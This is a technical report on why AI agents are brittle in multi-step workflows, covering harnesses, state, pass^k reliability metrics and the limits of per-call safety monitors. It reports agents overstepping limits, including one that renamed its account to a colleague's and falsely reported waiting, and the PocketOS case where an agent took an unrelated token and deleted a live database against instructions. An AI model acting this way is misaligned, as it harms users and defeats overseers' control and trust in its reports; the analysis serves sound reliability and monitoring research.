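# Brittleness of AI agents in multi-step workflows: execution graphs, state transitions and delayed side effects

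## How an AI agent carries out a multi-step task

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task, such as fixing a bug, settling a customer's complaint or booking a trip, by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its output. The agent may search, edit files, send messages and spend money, and each action can change what later steps have to work with. *Brittleness* is the tendency of such a system to succeed on most attempts but fail badly on a repeat or after a small change in conditions. In agents, it depends largely on how the steps connect. For example, a wrong date in a booking can go unnoticed until a later step relies on it, or until someone checks the booking days after the agent has stopped.

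A language model alone can't carry out a multi-step task, because it only takes in text (and sometimes images) and returns text. A *model call* is one request to the model together with the output it returns. Other software, called the *harness*, has to read that output and act on it. The harness assembles the model's input from the user's request, the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. When the output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search or a payment, the harness runs the tool (a *tool call*), adds the result to the input and calls the model again.

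One turn of this cycle, from decision through action to result, is a *step*. A *run*, which papers often call a *trajectory*, is all the steps the agent takes on one task. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Without feedback, such as the result of a tool call or of executed code, the model can judge its progress only from its own earlier output. The loop usually ends when the model's output states that the task is complete, and most developers also add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps.

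The harness includes the control loop, the isolated environment in which tools run, the layer that reads and writes memory, and the logic for retrying and recovering, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. It uses "agent" to mean the model and the way developers prompt it, whereas *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the model and harness together. The wider sense is better for studying failures, because some failures come from the harness alone. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one coordinating agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinator, and in 25 of those the harness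 then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had labelled these runs earlier mostly blamed one of the other agents.

Developers can fix the order of the steps in code or let the model choose it. Anthropic calls the fixed kind a *workflow* and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. This report, like other sources, uses "multi-step workflow" for both. A fixed travel workflow would always look up a fare, then a hotel, then take payment. A model-directed agent might start with the hotel, compare a second airline, retry a booking that timed out or ask the traveller a question. Developers can list every path through a fixed workflow beforehand and put a check between any two steps. When the model directs the process, nobody knows the path or its length until the run is over. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn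 a task of twenty operations into eighty. Anthropic recommends model-directed agents for open-ended problems where no one can predict the number of steps, but warns of "the potential for compounding errors".

Agents can still complete some long tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from a November update by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. Such figures measure a task's difficulty by the hours a human needs, usually at the level where the agent succeeds half the time. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are tidier than most paid work. Inside OpenAI, agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace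 79% of training-run checks*.

### A trip in six steps

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling when an agent's actions become permanent, uses a holiday booking to show that some actions are harder to undo than others. If the agent has to undo the booking, the airline refunds the held flight, the hotel keeps a fee, and nobody can unsend the confirmation email. The invented example below extends this one.

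A traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on 14 May and three nights in a hotel there, for no more than $900 in total. The agent reads a fare of $420 on the airline's site and places a free 24-hour hold on a seat. It books a room for $360, with a $60 fee for cancelling. It charges $780 to the traveller's card, emails a confirmation, and saves the traveller's preferences (morning flights, aisle seats) to memory for next time.

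| Step | What it reads | What it changes | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the fare | The airline's fare page | Only the model's input, which now includes "$420, 14 May" | Easy: the harness rebuilds the input |
| 2. Hold the flight | Fare and date, from the input | A seat in the airline's system | Free for 24 hours |
| 3. Book the hotel | Arrival date, from the flight hold | A room in the hotel's system | Possible, for $60 |
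| 4. Charge the card | Both prices and both booking references | $780 on the traveller's card | A refund offsets the charge but does not erase it |
| 5. Email the confirmation | Dates, references and amount | The traveller's inbox, and what the traveller now expects | Impossible: only a correction can follow |
| 6. Save the preferences | The request and the choices made during the run | The agent's stored memory | Easy, if the harness kept the old version and no later run has used the new one |

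Only step 1 reads the fare page. Every later step relies on what the input holds about that page, or on something another step derived from it. If the input holds the wrong date, the request to the hotel will still be well formed, and the hotel will accept it. The order of the steps is natural for a booking but unfortunate, because the charge and the email, which are hard or impossible to undo, come after most of the points where something could have gone wrong.

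### Where state lives

The run's *state* is the set of facts that later steps depend on, and a *state transition* is a change in state caused by an action. The six steps above read or change state in three places.

The model's current input is the text the harness has put into the latest model call. During a run, the model has only this text and what it learned in training to work from. Inputs have a maximum length, so on a long task the harness may summarise or drop older material. Chen and colleagues note that this lets a harness run a long task with a short input, at some risk to correctness. If a summary of the booking run includes "hotel booked" but omits "$60 cancellation fee", the model will plan any change of hotel as though cancelling were free.

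Stored memory consists of notes, files or database records that the agent keeps outside the input and that the harness can retrieve later, perhaps weeks later in a different run. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from a long input, with which it is often confused, because a system can accept enormous inputs and still start every session with nothing saved from earlier ones, and another can remember a user's seat preference without ever facing a long task.

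Outside systems hold the rest: the seat, the room, the charge and the email. These systems also change without the agent doing anything, such as when fares go up or other people book rooms.

The same tool call can have different effects depending on the current state. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with file paths after the agent had moved out of the project's main folder. The tool accepted relative paths, which start from the current folder, so the same path now pointed somewhere else. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, which don't depend on the current folder, and the same model then used it flawlessly.

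The harness can restore some of this state. Because it builds the model's input, it can save a copy, called a *checkpoint*, and later reproduce that input exactly. It can also restore stored memory and files in its own isolated environment if it kept earlier versions. It mostly cannot restore outside systems. Mohammadi and colleagues write that restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's memory "but not an email, booking, or remote API update" (an API is the interface one program uses to operate another).

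Suppose the harness crashes just after the card payment and restores a checkpoint from before the hotel booking. The restored input contains no record of the booking or the payment, but the hotel still has the reservation and the card has still been charged $780. Given that input, the sensible next action is to book a room, so the traveller ends up with two. Agent frameworks often keep no record of the outside effects a run has already produced, according to Wang and colleagues, so the harness may have no way to correct the input.

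Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run in a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and restoring a checkpoint would have reversed neither.

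Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not be enough to fix a failed run, even when nothing outside the agent has changed. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs on question-answering and programming tasks, nearly all of which touched no shared system. They judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, they judged that the restored agent would have repeated the mistake because it lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. These proportions are rough because the judgements came from a Claude model reading the logs under a written protocol, and nobody reran the agents to check.

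### States, actions and observations

Wang and colleagues write a run as an alternating sequence:

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ, xₙ

Each x is a state of the agent and the relevant part of its surroundings. Each a is an action, and each o is an observation, the result of an action. In the booking run, x₀ contains the traveller's request and no reservations. Action a₀ reads the fare page, o₁ is the page's content, and in x₁ the model's input includes the fare. Action a₁ requests the hold, o₂ is the airline's reply, and in x₂ the airline has set a seat aside.

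The agent receives the observation o₂ but never the state x₂, a distinction that is easy to forget when reading a log. If the airline replies "request received", the seat may or may not be on hold, and the model's next output has to be based on the reply alone.

To say whether a run went well, one also needs a specification of the task. Wang and colleagues give it four parts:

- G, a test that the final state has to pass. Here the traveller has a seat on 14 May, a room for the three nights from that date, and a correct confirmation.
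- I, conditions that have to hold wherever they apply during the run, such as total charges of no more than $900.
- A, the set of actions that the agent has permission to take.
- B, a budget of resources, say forty model calls.

A run completes the task if G is true of xₙ. Completing it *within policy* also requires that every action belongs to A and that the conditions in I hold. For example, an agent that cancels another of the traveller's reservations to free up money and then books the right trip satisfies G but breaks the specification. The specification may also let the agent stop early and hand the task back to a person, which counts as ending safely even though G is false. The run with the renamed account neither completed the task nor ended safely. G required a copied repository and a running server, and A did not include the agent's changes to the user directory.

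The terms *fault*, *error* and *failure* come from dependable computing, an older branch of engineering. A fault is the cause, an error is the resulting wrong state, and a failure is a breach of the specification. Suppose the airline's page lists 14 May and 15 May on neighbouring lines, and the model selects the 15 May fare instead of the 14 May one. That misreading is the fault. The resulting error is "15 May" in the model's input and, one step later, a seat on hold for the wrong day. The failure occurs when the run ends with a paid booking for 15 May.

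There is often time to act between the error and the failure. The airline's reply to the hold request probably shows the date. If the agent compares it with the traveller's request at that point, it can release the seat at no charge, and the run will have contained a fault and an error but no failure. Discovering the error after step 5 means a hotel fee, a refund and an embarrassing second email. Some faults leave no time to act. If the agent puts the traveller's full card details into a message to the hotel, it breaks the specification as soon as the message is sent, even if the trip goes well.

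## What brittleness means and how it is measured

An agent is *brittle* if it usually succeeds but can fail when a run is repeated or when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. It can pass a demonstration and a month of real use before this happens. The term doesn't fit a booking agent that gets only one trip in ten right, because that agent is bad at the task in general, and its users find out on the first day.

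*Inconsistency* is variation between runs under the same conditions. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which ranks models on simulated airline customer service, describes two runs of GPT-4o mini on the same request to cancel a ticket that was non-cancellable under the airline's rules. The model checked the booking and refused in one run, but in the other it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

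*Sensitivity* is a change in results after a small change in conditions, as when an agent books the right day for "14 May" but the wrong one for "14/5". *Severity* is how much damage a failure does, and it can differ widely between agents that fail equally often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One misnames a folder when it fails, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

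### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two booking agents each succeed in 90% of runs on a set of 100 tasks. The *steady* agent always completes the same 90 tasks and fails the other 10. Those 10 all involve flights that land after midnight, and the agent fails them because it books the hotel from the wrong date. The *erratic* agent has a one in ten chance of failing any task on any run.

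The steady agent's developers can find the pattern in its failures and send late flights to a person until they fix it, whereas the erratic agent's failures have no pattern. But the steady agent is also brittle, because it always fails if the traveller swaps a 7 p.m. flight, which it always books successfully, for one at 11 p.m. Repeating the same task would never reveal this, because every run gives the same result.

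Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that separates the two agents. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t in a single run, and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = the average over all tasks of (pₜ)ᵏ

The steady agent has a pₜ of 1 on 90 tasks and 0 on the other 10, so its pass^8 is 90%, the same as its success rate on a single run. The erratic agent has a pₜ of 0.9 on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

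An older metric with a similar name, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. At k = 8, it is still 90% for the steady agent but exceeds 99.99% for the erratic one. *Pass@k* is useful when a programmer can generate eight versions of some code, run tests and keep the one that works, but not when an airline customer gets only one attempt.

Nobody knows pₜ exactly, so researchers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average.

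### Why a success rate can't simply be raised to a power

Raising a published success rate to the k-th power gives pass^k only if the runs are independent and the tasks are equally hard for the agent. For the steady agent, this calculation gives 43%, while the true value is 90%. When tasks differ in difficulty, the average of the k-th powers of their success rates is always higher than the k-th power of the average rate.

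Real agents fall between the two imagined ones. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner, and ran each task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 72% of runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three runs on about 37% of them, failed all three on about 2% and had mixed results on about 60%. In fact it succeeded in all three on 58% (its pass^3), failed all three on 17% and had mixed results on 25%. So GPT-5.5 consistently succeeded or consistently failed on most tasks, but on a quarter of them a single run would have been a poor guide to the next.

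The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher average than Grok 4.5 (68.8% against 66.1%) but a lower pass^3 (50.8% against 52.3%). On CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 (68% against 67%) but a lower pass^3 (53% against 58%).

Runs are not independent when they share a cause of failure. If an agent never makes a mistake but its model provider is down one day in ten, each run has a 90% chance of success. Eight runs on the same day all succeed or all fail, so pass^8 is 90%, not the 43% expected from independent runs. The score is higher, but the failures arrive together, and every customer needs help at once. Stored memory can also link runs, if one run saves a wrong preference that later ones read. Zheng and colleagues prevented such links by starting every run from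 a fresh copy of the database, but an agent in daily use isn't reset this way.

### τ-bench, then and now

Yao and colleagues at Sierra built τ-bench to test customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while using tools that read and change a database. The original version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o, the best model tested in 2024, completed an average of 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance that it completes the same task in all eight of eight attempts, was below 25%.

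The fall from 61% to 25% is evidence of inconsistency, but the 25% also shows that GPT-4o handled some tasks dependably, since pass^8 would have been 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard. The repeated runs were not quite identical, because Yao and colleagues let the simulated customer's wording vary. Their pass^k therefore combines inconsistency with sensitivity to phrasing.

OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, continuously runs a later version of the airline test. In its snapshot of 3 December 2026, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0%, and 27 other entries were within four points. These scores are average success rates, not pass^k, and OpenRouter warns that they shift when a different model plays the customer, so they are not directly comparable with the 35% from 2024. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host the models, because even weak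 models score fairly well.

Scores fall again on harder tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) keeps pass^k but moves the setting to a bank, where the agent has to search 698 documents to find the rules and to learn that some of its tools exist. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page is 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max.

### Reliability as a set of separate measures

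Pass^k measures only whether runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, divided reliability into twelve measures under four headings, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and a corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, with changed data formats and with injected tool faults.

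| Heading | What Rabanser and colleagues measured | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeat runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Success after rewording, format changes or tool faults, as a share of normal success | Most models near the maximum on formats and faults; modest gains on rewording |
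| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and is higher on the tasks it gets right | Confidence matches success better on average; on GAIA it is no better at singling out failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does | Fewer violations |

Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of this score because an average can hide the catastrophic actions of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

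The size of the gap depends partly on how the measures work. Two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum, so they could hardly rise. For consistency of outcomes, each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, while a better one that succeeds in half its runs on each task scores 0, so consistency can fall as a model becomes more capable. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark, and others might give different results. Still, the finding that newer models remain inconsistent doesn't depend on the combined score, and the gap between GPT-5.5's average and its pass^3 on other tasks agrees with it.

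Capability and reliability need separate measures because an agent that sometimes fails can be highly capable without being reliable, as the two booking agents show. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect capability would ensure reliability, since an agent that never fails is trivially consistent.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) examines how the different kinds of stress combine. It defines a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), as the chance that k runs all succeed when the experimenter alters the request by an amount ε and makes tools fail at a rate λ. The experiments tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 short tasks, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% when Gupta reworded them, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through.

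That is a difference of 14 runs out of 160 at each level. Both models are old, and Gupta ran each configuration only twice, so the surface is more useful for designing tests than for its numbers. Another limit, raised in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), is that nearly all agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, use tasks a person could finish in minutes. Learning how failure builds up over time requires repeated runs of longer tasks.

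### Telling variation from failure

Two runs of the Lisbon booking might end with rooms in different hotels, both within budget and available on the right nights. The traveller has lost nothing, so the difference arguably shouldn't count against the agent. The same is often true of differences in the route an agent takes. Rabanser and colleagues agree that varied output is a virtue in a brainstorming tool, and they suggest leaving similarity of actions out of the score where flexibility matters more than an auditable routine. Pass^k counts only whether each run succeeded, so it doesn't penalise variation itself, but the result depends on how success is defined. A benchmark that compares the final database with one stored answer would mark one of the two hotels as a failure.

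Yao and colleagues dealt with this by writing tasks that have only one correct final state. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time. So they rewrote each request until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to look for tasks it rarely or never solved. Gupta's flight tasks instead check particular facts, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat, and accept any state in which those facts hold, like the test G in the previous section. An agent could therefore book the right flight, cancel an unrelated one and still pass, unless someone thought to check for that. Comparing the whole database would catch the extra cancellation.

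Neither kind of check catches a broken rule that leaves no trace in the final state. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it. An agent can also pass by doing nothing. In the forbidden cancellation on OpenRouter's page, an agent that ignored every request would have passed because the database would not have changed. The checks can also reject a correct answer. One task requires the agent to tell the customer "23553", so the more exact "$23,552.50" fails.

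Some benchmark answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, the official answers to some of the excluded tasks cancelled flights that the policy said not to cancel, and other tasks asked for bookings on dates already past. In the results, an agent that handles such a task correctly every time looks the same as one that fails it every time.

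A benchmark that changes the conditions also needs a measure of how much runs differ when nothing has changed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, on 24 tasks. With no faults injected, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Without that baseline, an experimenter who saw 60% agreement after injecting a fault could have blamed the fault for all of the 40% disagreement. Compared with the baseline, only one of Kraishan's four injected tool faults, the removal of a tool, clearly reduced agreement. Kraishan counted two end states as the same only if every recorded field matched, so some of the runs that differed may still have both met the task's requirements, like the two Lisbon hotels. Counting those cases would require checking both end states against the requirements.

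## Why a single model call is not the unit of risk

Pass^k and similar measures score whole runs. Many safety checks for agents work on a smaller scale. They examine one proposed tool call, compare it with a list of rules or ask a second language model about it, and then allow or block it. This treats the single call as the unit of risk, as though one could sort calls into safe and dangerous ones without looking at anything else. The argument against doing so has three premises:

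1. A model call produces only output. Any harm comes from what the harness, or a person, does with that output.
2. The harm an action does depends on the state it meets.
3. That state depends on earlier steps, and on changes that other people and programs make.

A check that looks at one call without knowing the state it runs in can miss harm. It can still catch calls that are harmful in almost any state, such as one that publishes a customer's card number.

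To test whether harm depends on state, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of office workflows for *LatentRiskBench*. Both workflows in a pair end with exactly the same action, but only one breaks company policy. For instance, sending out a marketing campaign may be fine if a manager has approved it but a violation if nobody has. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations. A second checker was also given the earlier steps and the current records of approvals, destinations and data sensitivity, and had to work out the state before judging. It caught 96% of the violations and correctly passed 94% of the harmless workflows. Both checkers used GPT-4o-mini, and the gap was about as large with four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

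Cong and colleagues chose cases in which no single action would reveal the violation, so the 9% doesn't show how common such cases are. But the pairs do show that the same action can be acceptable in one state and unacceptable in another, and that a checker can usually tell the two cases apart when given the state.

### Runs in which every step passes its check

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, give the argument a formal version. Let safe(aₜ | contextₜ) be a check on action aₜ given its immediate context. *Safety drift* occurs when

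safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every t, but the run as a whole violates a safety condition.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves what it needs in a working file and sends a message through an outside email service. Each step is a normal part of the job, but the message contains raw customer data as well as the summary.

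Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, in 357 runs. They described the state after each step by three facts: the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules turned these facts into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". A run reached "violated" if the agent had read sensitive data and then done something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email.

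All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs did. The 100% rate may be too high because the rules ignored what a message contained. An agent that removed every private detail before sending its email would still have counted as leaking data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then compared several ways of spotting a violation, using 72 runs that they had set aside.

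| Check | Violating runs caught (of 38) | Safe runs wrongly flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag network tools, and code run on sensitive data | 17 | 19 |
| Ask Claude Haiku about each action alone | 20 | 13 |
| Ask Claude Haiku, showing it the three latest actions | 22 | 16 |
| Track the risk level across the run | 36 | 4 |

The last check uses a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. From the recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often agents moved from each risk level to each other level. An agent at "mild" had a 13% chance of going straight to "violated" on the next step, a 74% chance of staying at "mild" and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", from which the chance of a violation was 7% per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps was therefore

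0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

It was 46% within five steps and 85% in communication tasks. The check raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold, on average 3.7 steps before the violation.

The comparison favours the Markov chain, which tracks the same three facts that define a violation. If Claude Haiku read an email and correctly judged it harmless, that judgment could still have counted as a miss under the rules. The results also only partly fit the formal definition, because Claude Haiku caught 20 of the 38 violating runs when it looked at one action at a time, so every step passed that check in at most 18.

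Dhodapkar and Pishori also claim that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from their model's assumptions that the risk level never falls and tasks never end. They acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and most of their technical runs did so without a violation.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

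According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do so, it looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds. Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane, adds in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in production, the live system.

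The request contained the token, the operation name and a volume ID, but almost everything that made it so harmful was outside the request itself.

| What made the request harmful | Where someone could have checked it |
|---|---|
| The volume held live customer data | Railway's records for that ID |
| The token gave access to the whole account | The token's settings at Railway |
| The deletion took effect at once | The behaviour of Railway's API, which differed from its website |
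| The backups disappeared along with the volume | Railway's documentation |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The user's instructions to the agent |

If the volume had held only test data, the same request would have been a nuisance. This supports the claim that harm depends on state. But the incident isn't a case of safety drift, because a careful check might well have flagged two of the steps on their own. The agent used a token from an unrelated file, and it deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete.

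When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply included a list of the safety rules it had broken and a claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. News reports emphasized this "confession". It is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards in answer to a question.

Accounts of the damage conflict. Crane wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable",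 that the company also keeps copies at another site, and that it recovered all the data.

The two accounts are compatible if Crane was describing what he could see at the time. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, attributed news of the recovery to both sides. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" in a summary marked as AI-generated. The later reports make a permanent loss unlikely, but the outage still lasted more than 30 hours.

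Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he conceded that the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to a different project or environment would not have reached the live database. But Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, and none of the types Abdelwahab described is limited to one kind of operation.

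### Would a gate on the deletion have been enough?

One objection is that a single destructive call did the damage at PocketOS, so a gate on that call would have prevented it without any analysis of the whole run. For this incident, that is mostly right. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company extended this delay to its API after the incident. The delay works even if nobody knows about the mismatched credential or the agent's plan.

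However, gates protect only the routes someone has thought to cover. Railway had a gate on its website, but the agent used an older API route without one. Crane's agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but an instruction in the model's input doesn't block a request.

If the gate is human approval, the approver needs to know the state too. Someone who sees "delete volume 3d2c42fb" while working in staging may well approve it, especially when the live volume has the same name. People also can't review every action. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may make thousands of tool calls while its human operator reviews only a handful of decisions.

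Harmful calls are hardest for a gate to catch when they are of a common type. Deleting a volume is rare and obviously risky, but office agents send emails all day. The simplest check in Dhodapkar and Pishori's comparison flagged actions largely by the type of tool. It wrongly flagged more than half of the safe runs and missed more than half of the violating ones.

A gate on the final call also acts late. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains models to intervene in runs, distinguishes between the first action that reveals preparation for something unsafe, the first unsafe action, and the action that causes the harm. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a token before deleting the database. A gate only on deletion would have saved the database, but the agent would still have had a token with access to the whole account and could have used it for something else.

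A gate on one call can be a good safeguard even though the call isn't the unit of risk. Deciding which calls need a gate still requires understanding the runs they occur in and the systems they affect.

### Would a check with the full history be enough?

Another objection is that context matters but can be handled by a check on each call. Before each action, the check would receive everything that has happened in the run so far.

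There are conditions under which checking every step is enough, and *ToolGate* (2026) sets them out in a proof sketch. Let Inv be an *invariant*, a condition that has to be true in every state. If Inv is true of the starting state S₀, and the harness permits a step only when

Inv(Sₖ) implies Inv(Sₖ₊₁),

then Inv remains true however long the run is. The proof is by induction: each safe state leads only to another safe one. In the Lisbon example, suppose the harness keeps a correct running total and refuses any charge that would exceed the traveller's $900 limit. No sequence of permitted charges can then break it. The proof assumes that the check knows the true state and that every tool does exactly what its specification promises.

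Even then, the invariant only rules out bad states and doesn't ensure that the task can still be completed. If the agent first books a non-refundable hotel for $500, the total is well under $900, but the $420 flight no longer fits. *AgentBoundary* (2026) defines a safe next action as one that respects the constraints and leaves some way to finish the task. Checking this requires looking at what could happen next as well as what has already happened.

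The history of a run often isn't enough to work out the true state. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) builds this problem into its tests with a hidden setting that determines whether an operation took effect. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) give the example of an agent that sends a presentation to an internal mailing group, as the user asked. The record of the run looks fine, but the group includes an address outside the company, which someone would discover only by looking up the group's members.

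Setia and colleagues also measured how much each source of evidence contributes. One language model read the record of each run, including every tool call and the agent's final message. Another, which never saw the record, inspected the files and other systems that the agent had left behind. On 127 harmful outcomes, the results were:

| | Record showed harm | Record did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection found harm** | 66 | 33 |
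| **Inspection did not** | 10 | 18 |

Even a judge with the complete record missed 51 of the 127 harms, and inspecting the outside systems revealed 33 of those 51. The inspection also missed things. In one case it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed, because that would have required knowing what was there before the run. Many of the tasks tested deliberate misuse, so the proportions may differ for ordinary mistakes.

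Setia and colleagues found that a judge given both the record and access to the outside systems missed more harms than one that only inspected the outside systems. On one set of tasks, it also made about half as many tool calls to gather evidence. They recommend using separate judges for the record and the outside systems, and investigating if either reports harm. This caught 86% of the harms but raised more false alarms than reading the record alone.

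A check may also miss a violation even when it has the history needed to detect it. In the experiments by Cong and colleagues, a rule-based check that read all the earlier steps missed 92% of the violations that depended on state. GuardAgent, a system that reasons about the run, missed 39%.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 596 mostly synthetic runs with no attacker. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80 out of 100 at identifying unsafe runs after they had ended, compared with 91 for trained people. On runs cut off just after the first risky action, which is closer to the information available to a live check, the best score was 64, by GPT-5.5. Models tended to classify the shortened runs as safe. Stronger models are now available and may do better, but no model can recover a fact that the run's history doesn't contain.

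Some harms also depend on what happens after the check. Suppose an agent saves customer records in a working folder. No harm is done if it deletes the folder at the end of the run, but the customers' data leaks if a colleague shares the folder with a supplier the following week. The history up to the save is the same in both cases, so a check at that point can only estimate the risk of a leak.

Giving the check access to outside systems and a forecast of later steps could improve it further. That would be a sensible design, but the check would then assess the run and its surroundings before each agent action instead of judging a single call.

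### Choosing a larger unit

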